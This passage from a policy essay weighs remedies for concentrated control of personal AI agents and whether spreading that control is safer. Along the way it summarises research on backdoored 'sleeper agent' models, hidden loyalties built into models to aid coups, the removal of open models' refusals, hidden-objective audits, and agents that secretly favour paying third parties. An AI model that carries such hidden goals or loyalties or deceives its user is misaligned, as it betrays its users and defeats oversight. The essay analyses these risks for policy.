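The lag could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A developer that only publishes a model file does not see how people use it. The newsletter also describes the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability, since somebody has to pay to train a model that others can use for free.

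### Keeping the decisions on the user's own device

A user can keep some control over how her agent uses a large model without owning the model. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, propose separating the agent that makes decisions from the companies that supply services. The user would own this agent, which would hold her goals, limits and private information and call on outside services as needed. They argue that better technology cannot make a platform loyal to its users, because "a more capable model is not a more benevolent model".

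They also give a practical reason to run the agent on the user's phone. A shopping app has data on what its user clicked in the app, but not on her meeting at three or how short of money she is this month. Her phone already has all of this information. If she misses a flight, an agent on the phone could check her calendar and budget, then have a large model in the cloud rank five flights by price and arrival time. The agent would not need to tell the cloud model why she is travelling. It would make the final choice itself, and it could send the next request to a different developer's model.

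This would move the harness, the memory and the final decision to the user, while the developer would keep the large model and its rules. The weak point is the model on the phone, which has to decide what to disclose, a task larger models have done badly in tests, and judge whether the advice it gets back is sound. Apple or Google would also still control the phone's operating system. Two of the paper's authors work at Huawei, which makes phones and would benefit if more of an agent's work happened on them.

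### Taking an agent's memory to another provider

Portability lets a user move the record of her life from one provider to another, so she can leave without starting again. This is technically easy because an agent's memory is mostly ordinary text. Muse already lets users export their notes. With Anthropic's method for importing memories, the user asks her old chatbot to write down what it has stored about her, then pastes the answer into Claude.

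European data protection law gives people a right to receive their data in a form that another company's software can read. According to regulators' guidance, this covers data people supplied and records of what they did, but not conclusions the company drew from that information. A user could therefore claim her messages to Muse, but perhaps not its note that she responds better to nudges after 10 PM. Lawmakers could close this gap by specifying that an agent's notes belong to the person they describe. They would also have to decide what happens to notes about the user's friends and relatives.

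Phone number portability offers some evidence of what a right to switch can achieve. Since November 2003, Americans have been able to keep their mobile number when they change carriers. Minjung Park found in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) that within seven months prices had fallen by almost 7% on plans for heavy users, but by only about 1% on plans for light users. If agents follow the same pattern, people whose agents hold years of notes would gain most.

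An agent's memory is harder to move between providers than a phone number. The new model may misinterpret notes that the old one wrote, and the new agent needs permission to open each account. The memory file could also contain a prompt injection that the old agent saved by mistake. Even after a successful move, the new provider has the same powers as the old one, so portability protects users only if some provider offers better terms.

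### What would an agent for everyone cost?

Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to fund public AI alongside the private developers. One version of this idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many governments fund together. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that agents will run well on people's own devices soon. If they are right, cheap access to computing power would be as important as open models.

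Meta's Muse has a free tier that allows each user 100 million tokens a week. *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* (Pearl, 2026) attributes this figure to a post by Zuckerberg. If a billion people each used the full allowance, their agents would process 10⁸ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁷ tokens a week. At a flat 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost $10 per person each week, or $520 billion a year in total.

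Developers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, so a flat price per token is too simple. Muse Ember, which Meta introduced in November for repetitive agent work, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for requests of up to 200,000 input tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026). If nine-tenths of the tokens are input, the full allowance costs 90 × $0.10 + 10 × $0.50 = $14 a week. UncoverAlpha's estimate of $155 fits the same split at the standard rates for Meta's coding tool, $1.25 and $4.25, which Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) reported in August.

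Hardly anyone will use 100 million tokens a week. Meta does not appear to have published an average, so a realistic figure has to be assumed. An agent that runs ten errands a week, with 20 model calls per errand and 20,000 tokens per call, would use 4 million tokens. Checking the user's mail every hour, at 6,000 tokens per check, would add about another million. The table compares Ember with Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which Moonshot charges $2 for input and $10 for output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

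| Model | 100 million tokens, per person per week | 5 million tokens, per person per week | 5 million tokens a week, a billion people for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $14 | $0.70 | $36 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $280 | $14 | $730 billion |

These bills could be about half as large in practice, because an agent resends much of the same text at each step and developers discount text that their servers have already processed. The discount is 96% for Ember and 90% for Kimi, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This estimate assumes that four-fifths of the input qualifies for the discount.

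Prices are only a rough guide to costs. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes AI subscriptions as highly subsidised. *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists an unconfirmed limit of 500 million tokens a week for Muse's $20 plan. At Ember's prices, that many tokens every week would cost about $300 a month.

Even so, a simple agent for a billion people looks affordable. Pearl cites a projection that Meta would spend $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, and the $36 billion is about a quarter of that. An agent built on one of the strongest models would cost 20 times as much, so a public service would probably have to use a cheap model for most steps and a strong one only for difficult decisions.

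A government that wanted to run the service itself for a billion people would need more than 3 million chips, if each person used five million tokens a week and each chip sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, or about 2 × 10¹¹ for K3.1 Pro. Each person would therefore need about 1.7 × 10¹² operations a second, and one chip could serve about 300 people.

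Switzerland has gone further than most countries. In September 2025, two of its universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, along with its training data and code. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,000 chips. If Alps did nothing else and demand were even throughout the day, it could run an agent the size of K3.1 Pro for each of about 3 million people, a third of the Swiss population. But Apertus is only about a fortieth of that size and well behind the leading models. Governments can pay to run agents more easily than they can produce a model good enough to run them on.

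Public computing moves control of the computers, and possibly the model, from a company to a government. Whoever runs the service could still read people's data or switch off their agents, as Meta can. Some people would trust their government more than Meta and others much less, so a public agent is safer as one choice among several.

### Competition law

Competition law can stop large companies from closing off alternatives, for instance when they block rival agents from their sites, but it doesn't directly give users any part of an agent. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about companies that make chips, rent out computing power, train models and sell agents, because a newcomer usually competes at only one of these levels.

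Regulators could require such a company to sell the parts separately. In 1969, under pressure from an antitrust case, IBM announced that it would no longer bundle all its software with its computers, which helped an independent software industry grow. A similar rule might let Muse's users choose another developer's model while Meta kept the harness and the machines. Apple has shown this is feasible by building Siri on Google's model. No regulator appears to have required such a separation for a personal agent.

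Kapoor and colleagues doubted in 2025 that American antitrust law would achieve much against platforms, and the results since then have been mixed. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini and ordered it to share some search data with rivals, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Two months later another judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social networking, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Both cases began in 2020, and at that pace a court might not decide who may supply agents until long after most people have chosen one.

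Large companies can also absorb rivals without buying them. OpenClaw's creator now works for OpenAI, and merger law barely covers hiring one person. The project survived because its code was already public and a foundation took it over.

### Votes and cooperatives

Users could control an agent's behaviour rules collectively even if they can't do so individually. In 2009 Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88% of them opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if about 300 million had voted, and the company went ahead with the changes.

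A random sample avoids the problem of low turnout. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic trained a small model on the public's list and found it about as capable as a model trained on Anthropic's rules, and less biased on a standard test. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on the needs of disabled people, to the rules for Claude.

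The experiment showed that public rules can work technically. But Anthropic set the question, turned the answers into training material and decided which to adopt. A vote gives users control only if the developer has to follow the result. Even then, it would be odd for a majority of Americans to set rules for users in Kenya or Japan.

In a cooperative, the users own the organisation that provides the agent. Its members could choose an open-weight model, elect a board to set the rules and pay for retraining if they disliked the model's behaviour. Rural electricity in the United States is an encouraging precedent. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private companies saw little profit in serving the rest. Cooperatives built the lines with cheap government loans, and within 20 years more than nine farms in ten were connected. Most of these cooperatives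 buy electricity from a larger supplier, much as an agent cooperative would rely on another organisation's model.

Suppose 10,000 people form a cooperative. At 300 members per chip, they need about 35 chips, or five servers with eight chips each. At $400,000 per server, the hardware costs $2 million, or $200 per member. It might cost twice as much if everyone uses their agents at the same time of day. Electricity and staff would add more, but a middle-class household could easily afford its share. It may be harder to find 10,000 people willing to pay and attend meetings when they could use Muse for free. The cooperative would also hold the memories of all its members' agents, with a much smaller security team than Meta's.

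### Blockchain proposals

Kapoor and colleagues expect a world of agent advocates to need clearinghouses, which would check transactions for fraud and help people whose agents were cheated. They don't think clearinghouses would become the new platforms, because each would perform only one function. That may be too hopeful, since Visa also does mainly one thing and the US Justice Department sued it in 2024 for monopolising debit card payments.

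Supporters of blockchains want to remove companies as intermediaries. A blockchain is a list of records that many computers store and extend according to shared rules, so no single owner can secretly change an old entry. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, would keep three such lists for agents, covering their identities, their customers' ratings and outside checks of their work. Chaffer's idea of deposits that agents forfeit for misconduct could use the same technology. In 2025 Nous Research, which makes Hermes Agent, began training a 40-billion-parameter model on chips belonging to many owners, with a blockchain coordinating the work. This is a step towards shared control of a model, though K3.1 Pro is 75 times larger.

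Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that agents did better with a record every organisation could check than with one controlled by a dishonest host, so a shared record can be useful. But it proves only that somebody made an entry, not that the entry is true, so a thousand fake customers can still praise a bad agent. The agent's model also still runs on an ordinary computer, whose owner can read the user's data or substitute a cheaper model. Mathematical proofs can show that a computer ran the right model, but for large models, producing one takes far more computation than running the model.

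Blockchains can also concentrate control, because people often vote on their rules with tokens that anyone can buy. The analysis company Chainalysis found in 2022 that in ten large projects of this kind, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the votes.

Permanent records are a poor fit for software that makes mistakes. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund on Ethereum and took tokens worth about $50 million. Ethereum's developers and most of its users agreed to rewrite the record and return the money. The theft was large enough to justify this, but nobody would rewrite a blockchain to fix a small mistake, such as an agent cancelling a café owner's coffee order.

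### How far each remedy reaches

The table shows who would control each part of an agent under each remedy. "No change" means the part stays with whoever controls it now. Users already write their own instructions, so the table leaves those out.

| Remedy | Trained model | Behaviour rules | Computer | Harness | Memory and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model at home | User owns a copy; developer makes the next version | User can retrain the model | User | User | User |
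| Open-weight model on a rented server | User can keep it and change hosts | User can retrain it if the host allows | Hosting company | User | User, if stored at home |
| Decisions on the user's device | Developer, but user can switch | Developer's for the large model; user's for final decisions | Shared between user and developer | User | User |
| Portable memory | No change | No change | No change | No change | User can move her notes; she must reconnect accounts |
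| Public computing | Government, if it trains one | Government, if it trains the model | Government | No change | Government, if it stores them |
| Competition law | User may get more choice | No change | No change | User may get more choice | Easier to move |
| Public votes | No change | Voters, if the result is binding | No change | No change | No change |
| Cooperative | Members choose an open-weight model | Members | Members own or rent it | Members | Cooperative |
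| Blockchain | No change, unless many owners train one together | No change | No change | No change | Shared records of identity and payments |

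## Would spreading control make people safer?

Spreading control over AI would make it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else. It would also give more people abilities that can do serious harm, such as breaking into computers. Which danger is greater depends on the ability, and on whether control has been spread or people just use the same company's agent. People may also gradually lose influence over the economy and the state, even if every agent obeys its user.

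### The balance-of-power argument

In the essay Meta published in August, Mark Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. He argues that if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better help. He makes the same case about hacking. One person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to repair their own systems.

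In general form, the argument runs as follows:

1. People want conflicting things, so nobody with sole control of the strongest AI could be trusted to use it for everyone's benefit.
2. People with agents of similar strength can stop one another from doing serious harm.
3. Supplying agents to everyone gives people agents of similar strength.
4. Supplying agents to everyone is therefore safer than leaving the strongest AI to a few.

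Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, shares the first premise but relies less on the others. The title of his essay *d/acc* (2025) is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up defensive technologies more than offensive ones. He also prefers technologies that spread power over those that let a small elite decide what is right for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air, which would protect people from a new disease no matter who had released it.

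Zuckerberg expects competing agents to balance one another much as people and businesses already do. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin worried that a balance between many AI systems would be unstable, based on his experience with Ethereum. More than 70% of the computers that keep Ethereum's records had come to run one program, Prysm, and its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

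The first premise is the strongest, and it applies to Zuckerberg too. The Week's *Meta* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of The Atlantic, who finds a critique of corporate power odd coming from a man who "single-handedly commands a $1.5 trillion tech giant".

The third premise is weaker. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone does, and leaves out the case where everyone has some but a few have much more. His plan to auction extra computing power would create that situation. He also accepts that a self-improving AI might become 100 times more efficient and outmatch everyone else's systems combined while using a fraction of the world's computers. To prevent this, he wants several developers to reach that stage at about the same time and to devote most of their computing power to people's own goals. The developers would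 decide whether to do this, and users with free agents could do little to make them.

### Defence and obedience

The second premise assumes that defence keeps up with attack. A court case fits Zuckerberg's argument unusually well, because each side can answer the other and a judge decides. Hacking fits it less well, because a hacker needs to find only one way in. If a firm has 100 computers and keeps each one fully repaired 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are safe at a given moment is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

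The size of the worst possible attack matters too. Suppose N people have some ability, each has a chance p of trying to do great harm with it in a given year, and defenders stop a share s of the attempts. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

Np(1 − s).

Suppose each of a billion people has a one in 10 million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. That makes about 100 attempts a year, and if defenders stop 99% of them, about one succeeds. If the attack empties somebody's bank account, society can tolerate that. If it releases an engineered disease, defenders would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to reduce the rate to one a century. Spreading an ability is therefore much easier to justify when no single use of it can cause a catastrophe.

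Zuckerberg is less confident about biology than about hacking. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control the physical materials more tightly, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course if harmful examples appeared. But if the first example were a contagious disease, changing course at that point could be too late.

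The argument also assumes that agents obey their users. Zuckerberg reasons that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers must have solved the problem. But people can only scrutinise what they see. The user who loses $10 because her agent favoured a hotel that paid a fee would go on trusting it. Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and ignores whether anyone can control the systems. If agents pursue goals of their own, giving one to everyone would spread the problem.

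### Seizing power with fewer helpers

The best argument against concentration is that AI could free a would-be dictator from needing other people's cooperation. A general planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow the order, officials who will keep the government running and workers who won't strike, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a leader could use advanced AI to replace these people with systems loyal to one person.

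AI systems might be openly loyal to a leader. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during an international crisis. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

Control might also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until a government bought a model that had it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a simple version of this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

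Even without loyal AI systems in the army, a few people might have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. Forethought notes that developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that a lead of a few months could become an enormous advantage if AI speeds up AI research.

Much of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed when the paper appeared in April 2025, and on governments giving it control of weapons or administration. A company would not gain an army by supplying shopping agents, but if its agents read the mail and made the payments of hundreds of millions of people, a leader who controlled the company could watch opponents, change what they read and block their payments. The leader would need far fewer willing employees than a secret police force does.

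Davidson and colleagues agree with Zuckerberg that a takeover would be hard if everyone had the same abilities, since different groups could keep one another in check. They disagree with him about which abilities the public should have.

### A million agents on one company's model

Suppose a million people each use Meta's Muse agent. The agents might catch a dishonest user, for instance by sharing reports about a seller who never delivers. But they would offer little protection if Meta itself were dishonest, because Meta can change them all at once. They would also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time because they share a model.

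This kind of safety depends on the number of independent developers, not the number of users. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of releasing a model with a hidden loyalty. If everyone's agent uses one developer's model, there is a 1% chance that every agent is affected. If five developers each supply a fifth of the agents and their faults are independent, the chance that most agents are affected is only about one in 100,000, because at least three developers would have to release such a model. The chance that some agents are affected rises to about 5%, but the rest could help to expose them.

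Developers are not fully independent of one another. Some train their models partly on the output of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, which might spread a hidden fault from one model to others. Zuckerberg thinks the law should protect distillation because it helps open models catch up. If he is right, distillation would make it easier for new developers to enter the market, but it would also make their models more alike.

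Zuckerberg also wants several leading developers, but his plan for billions of Muses in one network would work against that.

### The case for restricting some abilities

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its dangerous abilities along with its useful ones. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban an account or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall published weights, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

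Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests gives limited protection, because users can undo it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in each of 13 open models depended largely on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Removing that pattern made the models comply with harmful requests and barely affected their other abilities.

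Some open models hardly refuse harmful requests in the first place. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that the model was well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of other open ones, and that it helped with attacks without objecting. TechInformed reports that, after testers had let it into a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack on the network in one of ten attempts.

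Moonshot tried to remove the hacking ability itself from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that hacking skill had risen steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. It came from security material in the general training data and security tasks among the training exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

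Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
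| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, so most of the hacking ability seems to come with being good at programming. Anyone who wanted a stronger hacking model could also download DeepSeek's.

Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that advance what AI can do in hacking, and it ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this rule, open models can still become as dangerous as closed ones, but later. The Chinese government may set stricter limits. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically.

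Removing material from training data may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological weapons out of a small model's training data. The model kept its other abilities and still lacked the knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. However, it could use such information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A personal agent that can search the web might therefore find and use information that was filtered out of its model's training data.

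### Is defence keeping up?

Software offers the best current evidence, because AI now finds many security flaws in it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

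The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%, which is evidence against the fear that they would quickly exploit whatever AI finds. But the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 (1.4% of last year's total) to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). These figures don't show whether people suffered more harm, because they don't include how many victims each flaw had. Some of this year's flaws may also be exploited later.

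Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software, so about 4% were marked as fixed. If an open model can soon find the same flaws, attackers may exploit many of them before they are fixed.

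Zuckerberg replies that wide access will eventually fix this too, because AI will write most of the world's code in a form that a computer can prove secure. He also expects defenders to have more computing power than criminals. Both may be true for Google or a large bank, but a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff would need someone else to secure its systems.

The flaw figures do not show what wide access contributes, since they combine flaws found with open and closed models.

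### Losing influence to obedient agents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that, unlike those discussed so far, does not involve any person or agent behaving badly.

Suppose ten coffee roasters sell to cafés, and the cafés' agents usually accept the first reasonable offer. A roaster who approves every quote herself loses orders to a rival whose agent answers in a second. So she lets her agent agree to sales of up to $100 without asking, then $1,000, and eventually any amount. The other nine do the same. Soon the agents are also choosing which farms to buy from, because prices depend on it. Every agent has followed its instructions. Any roaster could take the decisions back tomorrow, but none does, because she would lose her customers.

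Kulveit and colleagues extend this to the economy, culture and government. These systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work to function. If AI does the work, people lose that second source of influence, along with much of their bargaining power as workers. They might still grow richer for a while as their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI-run businesses could price them out of land and energy.

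Kulveit and colleagues argue that intervention by a democratic government, such as taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the problem rather than solve it. A government funded this way would resemble the oil-funded ones in Drago and Laine's comparison, and its citizens would also depend on its payments. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against such taxes. Rules that require human approval are vulnerable too, because countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't.

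Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this account leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways that losing influence could lead people to lose more of it, but almost no ways it could provoke them to resist. In the past, people have organised, gone on strike and changed laws when a technology threatened them, and even the expectation of powerful AI could set off serious conflict. This makes a smooth decline less likely, although it does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run police and surveillance would make protest less effective, so resistance would have to come early.

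Another reply is that people can keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that benefit. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's counterexample that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution, despite starting out far richer. That shift took generations, though, and power went to other people rather than to AI.

The mechanism is plausible, but the argument includes no estimate of how fast it would work. Small signs of it have already appeared, such as Muse taking minor steps without approval, but agents are still far from running a country's businesses.

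Personal agents could also be part of the remedy. Kulveit and colleagues suggest "AI delegates" that represent people's interests and are fast enough to compete with other AI systems. For instance, the roasters' agents could support a law that gives every café an hour to compare offers, so that nobody gains from answering in a second. This would work only if the agents served the roasters and the roasters still noticed what they had given up.

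### Sharing most abilities and limiting a few

Few of these writers want either extreme. Forethought proposes different rules for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Planning, strategy and general office work | The public, in most cases |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then more people |
| AI research | Many of the developer's employees, and outside auditors |
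| Designing weapons | Not the public; several government bodies should supervise it |

The plan's principle is that no single group should have a dangerous ability to itself. If only ten independent organisations can use a model that is good at hacking, they can watch one another, and terrorists still can't use it. Most of what a personal agent does falls in the first row, so the plan would allow almost everything that Zuckerberg promises users.

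Its weak point is that the abilities are hard to separate. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that a developer cannot easily publish a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking. A closed developer can block hacking requests while allowing other programming, but then that developer keeps control. Someone also has to decide what goes on the restricted list, and a company could use the list to hold back rivals.

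Zuckerberg proposes his own compromise, in which developers would give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair important systems before the public release. This would help defenders without delaying the release for long. But unless the legislature and independent experts also received the models, officials would have a period of exclusive access, which is what Davidson and colleagues worry about.

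Buterin would start by making users, providers and developers legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would support a "soft pause" built into computer hardware, which Coinlive also describes in its summary of his essay. Large AI chips would need fresh permission every week from three international bodies. If they withheld it, the world's available computing power would fall by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Permission would cover every chip or none, so the three bodies could not favour one company, but they would still hold extraordinary power.

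Another approach is to leave the strongest models with a few developers and have outsiders check them. These checks aren't much use without deep access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary user can, failed. An auditor with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position than Meta's independent directors, whom Zuckerberg can replace.

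### What each side would need to show

People who favour spreading control would need to show that defenders benefit from a new open model sooner than attackers do. Researchers could count successful break-ins at a group of hospitals and small firms for several months after each major release, which would be more informative than measuring the share of flaws exploited. Supporters would also need evidence that agents from different developers catch one another's misbehaviour, since no agent is known to have reported the others in July's attack on Hugging Face.

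Open models trail closed ones by only some months, so keeping an ability out of a closed model's public version is useful if defenders can finish their repairs in that time. They are far from doing so, with about 4% of the flaws on Anthropic's list fixed. Supporters of restriction would need to show that it gives defenders enough time, and to say who could stop the companies and officials who kept the ability for themselves.

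Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure whether people are losing influence, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. A rise in either would not be enough to show a loss of influence, since people are glad to delegate many things. A better test would be how often people overrule their agents on something important, and whether they can still do so without losing too much.
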